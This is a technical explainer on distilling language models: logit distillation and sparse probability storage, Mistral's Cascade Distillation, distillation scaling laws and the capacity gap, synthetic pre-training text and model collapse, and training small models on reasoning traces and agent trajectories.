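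Ordinary training would reach the same probabilities if the prompt appeared often enough with different continuations, but most long passages appear only once. Goyal and colleagues estimate the difference in a simplified model where each token depends only on the one before it. For a token with *p* possible continuations and an acceptable error of ε, ordinary training needs roughly *p*/ε² times as many examples as distillation. With three continuations and an error of 0.1, that is 300 times as many. The estimate ignores constant factors and assumes a perfect teacher. When a prompt has only one correct continuation, such as "2+3=", the teacher adds nothing to the text.

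Language models usually don't need the raised temperature that Hinton and colleagues used for their classifiers. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study led by Apple, tested temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and got the best students at 1. Temperatures above 3 made students worse, especially small ones. According to the study, text has many valid continuations, so the unmodified probabilities already contain the information the student needs. At a higher temperature, more of the training would go into matching the teacher's probabilities for implausible tokens.

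### Storing the probabilities

Running the teacher alongside the student uses memory and slows training. A developer can instead run the teacher once, save its probabilities and use them to train several students. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained students 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast with a saved selection of the teacher's probabilities as with the teacher running alongside.

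Saving every probability is impractical. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each token of text needs 262 kilobytes. A trillion tokens would need 262 petabytes, roughly as much data as the Large Hadron Collider collected in its first ten years. *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives almost the same total, 260 petabytes, for two trillion tokens with a vocabulary of about 32,000 and four bytes per probability.

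Google's solution in *Gemini 2.5* is to keep probabilities for only *k* tokens at each position. The report does not give *k*. If *k* were 100, for example, each position would need 100 two-byte probabilities and 100 four-byte token numbers, or 600 bytes. A trillion tokens would then take 600 terabytes, about 1/440 of the space needed for the full set of probabilities.

### Which probabilities to keep

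In pre-training, distilling from only the teacher's *k* most probable tokens, the obvious choice, can be worse than no distillation. Anshumann and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter teacher to train 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens.

| Training target | Student's loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|
| The text alone | 2.81 |
| 12 most probable tokens | 2.87 |
| 50 most probable tokens | 2.80 |
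| 300 most probable tokens | 2.76 |
| Random sample averaging 12 different tokens | 2.75 |
| All tokens | 2.75 |

Keeping only the top tokens sets the target for all others to zero. If a developer kept only "office" and "gym" from the earlier example, the probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35 would in effect become 0.53 and 0.47. Training would push the student's probability for "restaurant" toward zero, so its loss would be large whenever "restaurant" did come next.

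Anshumann and colleagues therefore drew tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities and used each token's share of the draws as its target. "Restaurant" would appear in about 24 percent of draws. The target at any one position is rough, but over many draws the targets average out to the teacher's probabilities. Training on these targets changed the smaller model's weights in a direction within 4 degrees of the one produced by the full set of probabilities, compared with 58 degrees when using only the 12 most probable tokens.

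Another remedy is to keep the top tokens and add the ordinary next-token loss. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using only the 128 most probable tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11. Giving the actual next token 30 percent of the weight brought the loss to within 0.01 of full distillation. Goyal and colleagues describe random sampling as common practice, citing Google's Gemma 3 report. They found no consistent difference between samples of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and the full vocabulary. Training on even a single sampled token worked better than training on the original text, perhaps because the teacher rarely produces the unusual tokens that real documents contain.

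Much smaller selections can work when the student is already a capable model. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning traces, using the token probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter one. Keeping only the 15 most likely of the 151,936 tokens at each position, plus the markers that open and close the reasoning, caused no visible loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Reading these 15 from storage shortened each training step by 38 percent. In these traces, the top 15 tokens held at least 99 percent of the teacher's probability at 93 percent of positions. The loss also compared the two models only on the kept tokens, so it didn't push the others towards zero. The number of tokens required varies by model family. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano needed about 131, and with fewer it failed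 to end its reasoning properly.

### What changes in the student

Distillation helps a student not only because its teacher has learned from more text. Goyal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens, then trained two 1-billion-parameter students on the same trillion, one with distillation and one without. The distilled student did better on most standard tests.

The largest gains came when the student could try a problem several times. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter students on 125 billion tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the distilled student and the ordinary one solved about the same share of problems on the first attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, the distilled student solved about 27 percent and the ordinary one 23 percent.

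Suppose, for example, that one answer is right 60 percent of the time and another is right the other 40 percent. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60 percent of the time, however many attempts it gets. A model that picks between the two at random is right only 50 percent of the time on one attempt, but has a 75 percent chance of finding the right answer in two attempts and 94 percent in four. Distillation teaches the student to give some probability to several plausible answers, which should also give later reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce.

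After a trillion tokens, however, the distilled student was worse than the ordinary one at finding a fact buried in a long text and at answering from a passage that contradicted what it had learned. Both tasks require copying a specific token from earlier in the text. The training document gives the right token with certainty, while an imperfect teacher gives some probability to wrong ones. Goyal and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance on both tasks, without lowering scores on the standard tests, by dropping the distillation loss at the 15 percent of positions where the teacher was most certain. Dropping it at 30 percent of positions did not improve copying further and lowered the standard scores.

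### Cascade Distillation

A student can start from a pruned copy of a larger model instead of random weights. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion. The procedure, which Mistral calls Cascade Distillation, alternates between pruning a model and using distillation to recover the performance lost.

The approach builds on Nvidia's Minitron (Muralidharan et al., 2024; Sreenivas et al., 2024), which also removes the least important parts of a large model and retrains the rest with distillation.

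To see what Mistral removes, it helps to picture the model as a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, whose length is the hidden dimension, and every layer modifies the list. Within each layer, a feed-forward block expands the list into a longer one and then compresses it again. Mistral runs a large batch of text through the model and prunes it in three ways:

- **Layers.** For each layer, Mistral divides the size of the output by the size of the input and averages the result over the batch. It keeps the layers with the highest ratios. Sreenivas and colleagues instead removed one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became, which takes more work.
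- **Hidden dimension.** Mistral uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. It applies one rotation to the whole network so that these directions come first, then cuts off the rest.
- **Feed-forward dimension.** Mistral measures how strongly each element of the expanded list responds to the text, on average, and keeps the strongest ones along with the weights connected to them.

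| Model | Layers | Hidden dimension | Feed-forward dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 16,384 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 34 | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 26 | 3,072 | 9,216 |

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Prune Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters.
2. Train the pruned model by distillation on passages of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. Copy the result and continue distillation on passages of up to 262,144 tokens. This produces the finished 14B base model.
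4. Return to the model from step 2, prune it to 8 billion parameters, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Prune the 8B short-passage model to 3 billion parameters and repeat them again.

Mistral Small 3.1 is the teacher at every stage, so the 3B model does not learn from the 8B model's probabilities, although it inherits some of the 8B model's weights. The loss is forward KL alone, which worked better for Mistral than any mixture with the ordinary next-token loss. The cascade goes through the training data once, with pruning along the way, so no model trains on text that an earlier one has used.

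### How much the cascade saves

Mistral trained the Ministral models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. It says Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. *Ministral 3* compares the Ministral base models with Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, but not with Llama 3. Mistral ran all the tests itself under the same conditions.

| Base model | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | TriviaQA (factual recall) | MATH (mathematics) | Multilingual MMLU |
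|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 83.7 | 70.3 | 62.0 | 75.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 67.6 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6 | 78.8 | 48.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4 | 63.9 | 57.6 | 70.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 79.3 | 68.1 | 62.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 67.7 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 73.5 | 59.2 | 60.1 | 65.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.6 | 64.0 | 29.4 | 51.6 |

The Ministral models roughly match Qwen3 models of similar size, scoring higher in mathematics and factual recall and slightly lower on most of the other tests. Gemma 3 12B scores higher than Mistral's 14B model on TriviaQA in Mistral's own figures, although Mistral writes that its model beats Gemma on every benchmark.

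Token counts exaggerate the saving, because the teacher must also process the text. Using the earlier rule of two operations per parameter to run a model and six to train it, and assuming 3 trillion tokens for each student:

- Training Qwen3 14B: 6 × 14 billion × 36 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations
- Training Ministral 3 14B: 6 × 14 billion × 3 trillion = 2.5 × 10²³ operations
- Running its teacher: 2 × 24 billion × 3 trillion = 1.4 × 10²³ operations

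The Ministral model therefore needs about an eighth of Qwen3's computation, although it uses only a twelfth of the tokens. For the 3B model, running the teacher takes nearly three times as much computation as training the student. Both estimates exclude the computation used to train Mistral Small 3.1, whose weights the students partly inherit.

The experiment also does not separate the effects of pruning, distillation and training data, and Mistral did not report a 14B model trained from scratch on the same text. The 14B student scored 67.6 on MATH, while the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 scored 55.8, so the teacher's probabilities alone are unlikely to explain the student's score. Better training text could explain the difference, as could using probabilities from a version of the teacher that had been trained further. Factual recall declined with model size, from 79.3 on TriviaQA for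 Mistral Small 3.1 to 59.2 for the 3B model.

### Predicting the student's loss

To choose a teacher, a developer would like to know in advance how good the student will be. *Distillation Scaling Laws* offers a formula based on 697 training runs, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the loss of the distilled student on ordinary text, and L_T is the teacher's. *N* is the number of parameters in the student and *D* the number of tokens in its training. L₀ is the loss the student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, which a second formula predicts:

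L₀ = 1.22 + (3,355 / N^0.408 + 18,186 / D^0.431)^0.452

The other letters in the first formula are constants fitted to the experiments: c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d₁ = 1.315, f₁ = 0.090, A = 2,243, B = 24,181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637 and γ = 0.764. The predictions are usually within about 1 percent of the measured loss.

The formula adds the teacher's own loss to a penalty for imperfect imitation. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, because its probabilities are harder to copy. The teacher's size and training data affect the result only by changing the teacher's loss.

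Take a student with 546 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. Ordinary training would give it a loss of about 2.52. The formulas predict the following results with distillation:

| Teacher's loss | Imitation penalty | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 2.61 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 0.21 | 2.41 |
| 2.0 | 0.38 | 2.38 |
| 1.8 | 0.55 | 2.35 |
| 1.6 | 0.78 | 2.38 |

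The worst teacher produces a worse student than ordinary training does. As the teacher improves, the student's loss falls and then starts to rise again. The last two rows are extrapolations to teachers stronger than any in the experiments, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

According to *Distillation Scaling Laws*, distillation uses computation more efficiently than ordinary training when two conditions hold. First, the student's training budget must be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. With enough text and computation, ordinary training always matches distillation, because the teacher only approximates the text that ordinary training learns from directly. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses, such as serving customers or training several students. A developer who has no teacher and wants only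 one small model would use less computation by training it directly.

Goyal and colleagues object that comparing methods at equal computation does not reflect how companies work. A company can compute the teacher's probabilities on cheaper chips, or save them while it trains the teacher. They also expect good text to become scarcer than computation, so they consider it more useful to compare students trained on the same amount of text. They did this in an experiment with a trillion tokens, and the distilled student scored higher on most standard tests.

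Apple's formula predicts loss on ordinary text, while Anshumann and colleagues also measured test scores, which can improve without a lower loss. When they trained their 300-million-parameter student on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, it reached a loss of 2.48 with or without distillation, but its average test score was 46.2 with distillation and 45.0 without. A developer who stopped using distillation once the losses were equal might therefore give up a small improvement in the model's abilities.

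### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

The rise at the bottom of the prediction table is an example of the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher produces a weaker student. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* reports that the best student often comes from a relatively small teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* attributes the effect to a difference in how well the two models learn, which has other causes besides their difference in size. In its experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student kept growing as the teacher improved, until the student could no longer benefit.

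Mistral found the same problem when it pre-trained the 14B model. Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3, even though Mistral did not penalize the larger teacher for its extra computation. One possible reason is that the student started as a pruned copy of Mistral Small 3.1 and so already resembled it, though *Ministral 3* does not test this.

In post-training, the stronger teacher was better. Mistral used Medium 3's probabilities during supervised fine-tuning, and all three Ministral sizes benefited. The paper doesn't explain the reversal from pre-training. A strong teacher may be easier to imitate at this stage because the student is more capable and has to match the teacher on a much narrower range of text.

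After ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the smallest reasoning model, with 3B parameters, repeated itself and sometimes never stopped writing. Logit distillation from Magistral Small 1.2, an existing Mistral reasoning model, made it less wordy and its later reinforcement learning more stable.

Post-training the teacher can improve the student's pre-training, even though a base model seems the natural teacher because it has learned to continue ordinary documents. Goyal and colleagues compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as teachers for 1-billion-parameter students: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, and one trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The reinforcement learning version produced the best student in mathematics and programming, and also on general language tests, which surprised them. Mistral got partly similar results with its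 3B model. An instruction-tuned teacher improved mathematics and programming but made almost no difference to factual knowledge.

### Weak teachers

If stronger teachers can be worse, a weak one might be good enough. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers in four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 10 to 300 billion tokens. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each teacher on 50 billion tokens, and compared the result with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The table shows the relative improvement in accuracy, averaged over 15 tests.

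| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

A teacher with fewer than half the student's parameters and less training still improved the student's accuracy by 1.3 percent. A teacher with the same size and training budget as the student, differing only in its random seed, improved it by 1.5 percent. The 8B teacher helped most after training on 30 billion tokens and helped less with further training, although its own test scores kept rising.

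These differences are small. The student trained without a teacher averaged about 40 percent, so an improvement of 4.3 percent is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also tried six values of λ for each teacher and reported the best one for each type of test, which tends to slightly overstate every teacher's benefit. The decline for the strongest teachers is more convincing because it also appears in how well the student predicts text from other sources. On that text, the benefit of the 8B teacher fell from 8.9 percent after 100 billion tokens to 7.2 percent after 300 billion.

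The best λ was usually 0.2 for the weakest teachers and 0.8 or more for stronger ones. Mistral's teacher was far stronger than most of Lu and Liu's, which may explain why Mistral preferred pure distillation while Lu and Liu found it generally worse than a mixture. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found a similar pattern. The student's loss barely changed for λ above 0.5, and lower values helped only with weak teachers.

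The results also limit what a developer can predict with Apple's formula. When λ was high, the teacher's loss predicted how well Lu and Liu's student model learned its own training distribution, whatever the teacher's size. It did not reliably predict the student's accuracy on tests or on other kinds of text, where smaller teachers with more training sometimes produced better students than larger teachers with a lower loss.

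A weak teacher is most useful when a developer is training a larger model and has only the previous generation to use as a teacher. It is less useful for downscaling. The 1.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens tied for the largest gain in student test accuracy, but the student still reached only about 42 percent, below the teacher's own 43.2 percent. The two models cost the same to run because they are the same size, so a developer who already had the teacher would have no reason to train the student.

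## Training data written by the larger model

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that most work on distilling reasoning trains the student on the teacher's text, partly because companies often keep their models' logits private. Large models now write documents for pre-training, worked solutions to problems, and records of an agent carrying out a task.

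### Synthetic textbooks and rewritten web pages

Microsoft's phi series of small models, which began in 2023, made generated pre-training text well known. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) credits the series with pioneering "textbook-style" text for this purpose. The idea was that clear explanations with examples and exercises would teach a model more per token than ordinary web pages. In its Phi-4 report, Microsoft argued that such text helps reasoning most in long training runs, where more web text adds little. It also acknowledged that a model trained this way may know fewer facts and make up more false ones.

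Kang and colleagues tested the idea at Meta by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared unfiltered web text with three kinds of text written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web.

Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained only on the originals, and models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. With a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text, a model reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as with web text alone in the longer training runs. A one-third share of textbooks also beat web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a two-thirds share did not. In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30 percent, while the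 best share of textbooks was often below 5 percent in the smaller runs.

Some of this gain could have come from ordinary filtering, because the original pages were unfiltered. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewritten text with a stronger baseline, a carefully filtered collection of web pages called DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.77.

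| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problem with solution | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four formats beat DCLM when half of the training text was ordinary web text. In the same mixture, pages simply paraphrased in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14 and did not beat DCLM.

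Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60 to 80 percent generated text, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Their different measures probably explain much of the gap. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text from sources such as Wikipedia, which favours training on ordinary prose. Niklaus and colleagues measured test scores, and training on millions of questions and answers prepares a model for the format of a test.

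Their detailed results support this. Text in the table format raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading test that asks questions about a passage, by 18.7 points, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking how an everyday description continues, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the benchmarks. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes how data comes to resemble them. Developers use benchmarks to find a model's weaknesses and generate data to fix them, so the data takes on the benchmarks' form. The resulting model can score well but disappoint its users.

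### How large the rewriter needs to be

In his plan for ever-smaller models, Karpathy assumed that a highly capable model would rewrite the training text. To test how capable that model must be, Niklaus and colleagues had five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 turn the same pages into mathematical problems.

| Size of the rewriting model | Score of a 1.2B student | Score of a 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|
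| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

Increasing the rewriter's size beyond 1 billion parameters brought almost no benefit, even for a student six times its size. Kang and colleagues found a higher threshold. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain and was worse at the Wikipedia style.

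Variety in the generated text mattered more than how reliably the generating model followed instructions. When prompted for a problem and a solution, Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B always produced both, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 1.7B gave a complete solution only 68 percent of the time. Yet student models learned more from SmolLM2's text, which was more varied. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 of Qwen3's began with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

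Niklaus and colleagues then used SmolLM2 to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 GPU-hours with a 70-billion-parameter model. The best part of FinePhrase gave a score of 17.18, compared with 13.49 for REWIRE.

These results suggest that rewriting helps mainly by rearranging information already on the page. A small model can do that, so this step does not need a frontier model. The finding may not extend to rewriting that adds reasoning the page lacks. When the prompt asked the model to analyse the page and plan before rewriting it, a 4-billion-parameter model outscored a 1-billion-parameter one, 14.58 to 13.72. The training runs were also short by commercial standards.

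When web text is scarce, the rewriter can also be trained to suit the student. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes training the student until it stops improving, then using reinforcement learning to train the rewriter to produce versions of the same documents that most help that student. The rewards also favour good writing and faithfulness to the source, which should make the rewriter less likely to invent facts.

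### When generated text causes model collapse

Model collapse is a decline in quality that occurs when successive models train on text from earlier ones. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, and each new model trains only on 1,000 documents from the previous one. The chance that the fact is missing from the first set is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. Once it is missing, no later model can learn it. If each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to 53 percent after two generations and 73 percent after five. If every generation also trains on the original documents, the fact never disappears.

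Developers can therefore reduce the risk by adding generated text to human text instead of replacing the human text. Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data*, a 2024 newsletter article, cites research from Stanford and MIT in which this helped models avoid collapse. The article also says that the best industry work filters generated text heavily. A third safeguard is to base each text on a source. In a quick test for *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Claude was asked for a short story about a historical event and wrote about the Lighthouse of Alexandria three times out of four. Including a different Wikipedia article in each prompt would supply variety and facts.

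Some researchers have predicted that even a small amount of generated text can damage a model. Kang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which 1 percent generated text was enough to cause collapse in a model with 124 million parameters. In Kang and colleagues' own experiments, rewritten web pages caused no such decline, and mixing them with web text improved the model. Generated textbooks did raise losses, as the theory predicts, especially in short training runs. These results fit the idea that a source document protects against collapse, since the rewritten pages stayed close to human text while the textbooks started from only a topic. But each model trained on one generation of synthetic text, so the experiments cannot show what would happen after several.

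### From questions to reasoning traces

For reasoning, the teacher's text contains a solution method that the student may not find by itself. DeepSeek's R1 students learned this way, and most later projects follow similar steps:

1. Collect questions from competitions, forums and textbooks, or have a model write them.
2. Have the teacher answer each question several times, writing out its reasoning.
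3. Check the answers. A program can compare a final number with the known solution or run tests on code, and a verifier model can judge answers that take other forms.
4. Remove traces that are badly formatted, repetitive or too long, and questions that are too easy.
5. Fine-tune the student on the remaining questions and traces with the ordinary next-token loss.

Methods differ mainly in what happens between sampling and fine-tuning, as *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) points out. For example, *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes a dataset with five traces per problem from the model AM-Thinking-v1. A 7-billion-parameter verifier compared each answer with the reference solution, and about 460,000 traces remained after this check.

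Suppose a developer has 100,000 questions, and the teacher answers each one 8 times in 10,000 tokens. If 40 percent of the answers are correct, and right and wrong answers are equally long:

- Traces generated: 100,000 × 8 = 800,000
- Tokens generated: 800,000 × 10,000 = 8 billion
- Traces kept: 800,000 × 0.40 = 320,000
- Tokens kept: 320,000 × 10,000 = 3.2 billion

A teacher with R1's 37 billion active parameters needs about 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations to generate the 8 billion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter student for one pass over the tokens that were kept takes another 1.3 × 10²⁰. The total is about 0.3 percent of the computation used to pre-train Ministral 3 14B, which helps explain why so many groups without large budgets work on reasoning traces.

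The average pass rate hides a bias toward easy questions. If the teacher solves one question 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, checking keeps about seven traces for the first question and usually one or none for the second. A developer can correct this by keeping the same number of traces for each question, or by sampling more answers to the hard ones.

### What OpenThoughts found

The most systematic public study of these steps is *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project to build open training data for reasoning models. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they changed one step, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

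The choice of questions had a large effect. The team compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, with R1 answering all of them. The best programming source gave an average score of 38.8, and the worst gave 21.6. Questions written by people had no consistent advantage over questions written by models. Selecting the hardest questions also helped. For programming, the team kept the questions that a small OpenAI model rated most difficult. For mathematics and science, it kept those to which a small OpenAI model gave the longest answers. These methods improved on random selection by about 4 to 6 points in mathematics and programming.

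Some of the other results were less expected:

| Decision | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Number of programming sources to mix | One: 39.9; two: 41.3; four: 38.6; eight: 37.0; sixteen: 36.4 |
| Answers per science question, after removing duplicate questions | One: 35.0; four: 35.8; sixteen: 36.2 |
| Checking mathematics answers | Random selection: 41.6; only answers that a GPT model approved: 40.0 |
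| Teacher for mathematics | Phi-4-reasoning-plus: 30.6; DeepSeek-R1: 41.6; QwQ-32B: 44.2 |

The number of examples stayed the same, so the training set with sixteen answers per question had a sixteenth as many questions as the set with one answer each. The student did just as well with either set, so a developer who runs out of good questions can generate more answers to the ones available.

Checking the answers did not help in these experiments. A trace with a wrong final answer may still contain useful reasoning, and checking tends to remove the hard questions that Guha and colleagues had found most valuable. The result may also depend on the student's size. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that in later OpenThoughts experiments, checking helped a 32-billion-parameter student but hurt a 7-billion-parameter one.

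QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though R1 outscored it on several tests, including by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. This may be because QwQ and the student are both based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which could have made QwQ's writing easier for the student to imitate.

The final dataset, OpenThoughts3, contains 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 programming and 100,000 science examples, with sixteen unchecked answers per question. The table compares the project's successive 7-billion-parameter models with DeepSeek's R1 student of the same size.

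| Model | Training examples | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (May 2023 to May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 12.7 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 25.3 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 38.7 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 | 38.0 | 48.7 |

The last OpenThinker model was trained on only 20 percent more examples than the one before but gained almost 15 points on AIME 2025, so better questions and a different teacher probably mattered more than the extra data. The model also slightly outscored several 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning.

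OpenThinker3 did not improve on every kind of question. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many fields, it scored 10.2 percent, while the Qwen model it started from scored 12.7 percent.

### Small students and long traces

Students much smaller than 7 billion parameters can get worse when they train on long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, call this the small model learnability gap. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on either short solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems or long ones from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model that often rechecks its work. The table gives the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

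| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter student scored highest, 45.9, when trained on a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones. Li and colleagues also compared two teachers that wrote short solutions, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The two smallest students learned more from the smaller teacher, and the 3-billion-parameter student did about equally well with either.

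Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Through the Valley* that the amount of data matters too. They trained students on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's traces. After 8,000 traces, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had fallen from 50 to 45 percent on three mathematics tests, but by 16,000 it was well above its starting point. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 32,000 to recover. Two of the smallest models never recovered. After all 220,000 traces, Gemma 3 1B had fallen from 24 to 15 percent, and Qwen2.5 0.5B from 14 to 11.

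Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to students learning to question and retry their answers before they learn to correct mistakes by doing so. After training on 8,000 traces, about 75 percent of the Qwen models' answers included second attempts and remarks such as "wait", up from less than 5 percent. On simple arithmetic problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30 percent. Longer answers give errors more chances to build up. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake will finish 20 steps without error 82 percent of the time, but 120 steps only 30 percent of the time.

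Li and colleagues had not compared the students' scores before and after distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues added that comparison and found that most of the students had got worse, whichever solutions they had trained on. The original experiment had therefore mostly measured which data did less damage. These Qwen models had already been trained extensively in mathematics, and training on 7,500 new solutions may have disrupted their existing skills more than it improved them.

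Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far better than the students, and trained students on all the problems their teacher solved. Distillation now usually helped. It worked consistently on eleven tasks, and on eight of those, small students still learned more from a 14-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one. In the comparison of long and short solutions, a similar pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. When one teacher was much better at a task, its students did as well as the other teacher's students or better. Most of that advantage came from the additional problems it solved. The tests were small and most results came from single runs, so the counts are approximate.

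Small models can learn from long traces if they have enough of them. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on 800,000 examples, and VibeThinker-3B, which rivals far larger models in competition mathematics, also started with fine-tuning on teachers' solutions. The learnability gap is mainly a reason not to train a model with 3 billion parameters or fewer on only a few thousand long traces. Below about 1 billion parameters, even a large set may not be enough. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) lists several remedies that researchers have tried since, including moving gradually to longer and harder traces and mixing answers the teacher wrote with its reasoning mode on and with it off.

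### Repetition in Ministral 3B

In a related problem, Mistral's 3-billion-parameter reasoning model repeated itself after plain fine-tuning. The training set already mixed short and long solutions, as Li and colleagues recommend, and Mistral had removed traces with excessive repetition. So the model was probably not just copying repetition from its training data.

*Ministral 3* does not explain why training on Magistral Small 1.2's token probabilities helped. The probabilities may have given the student more information about when to stop, because they show how likely the teacher was to end its reasoning at each position.

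Mistral also discouraged loops in a later stage of training, in which the model wrote two answers to each prompt and learned to prefer the better one. An answer that looped forever automatically counted as the worse one.

### Recording an agent at work

An agent runs a command or calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, often for dozens of turns. To teach a smaller model this behaviour, developers record a larger model doing it and fine-tune the smaller one on the record, called a trajectory. They usually compute the loss only on the tokens the larger model wrote, because the smaller model needs to learn which commands to give, not how to predict their output.

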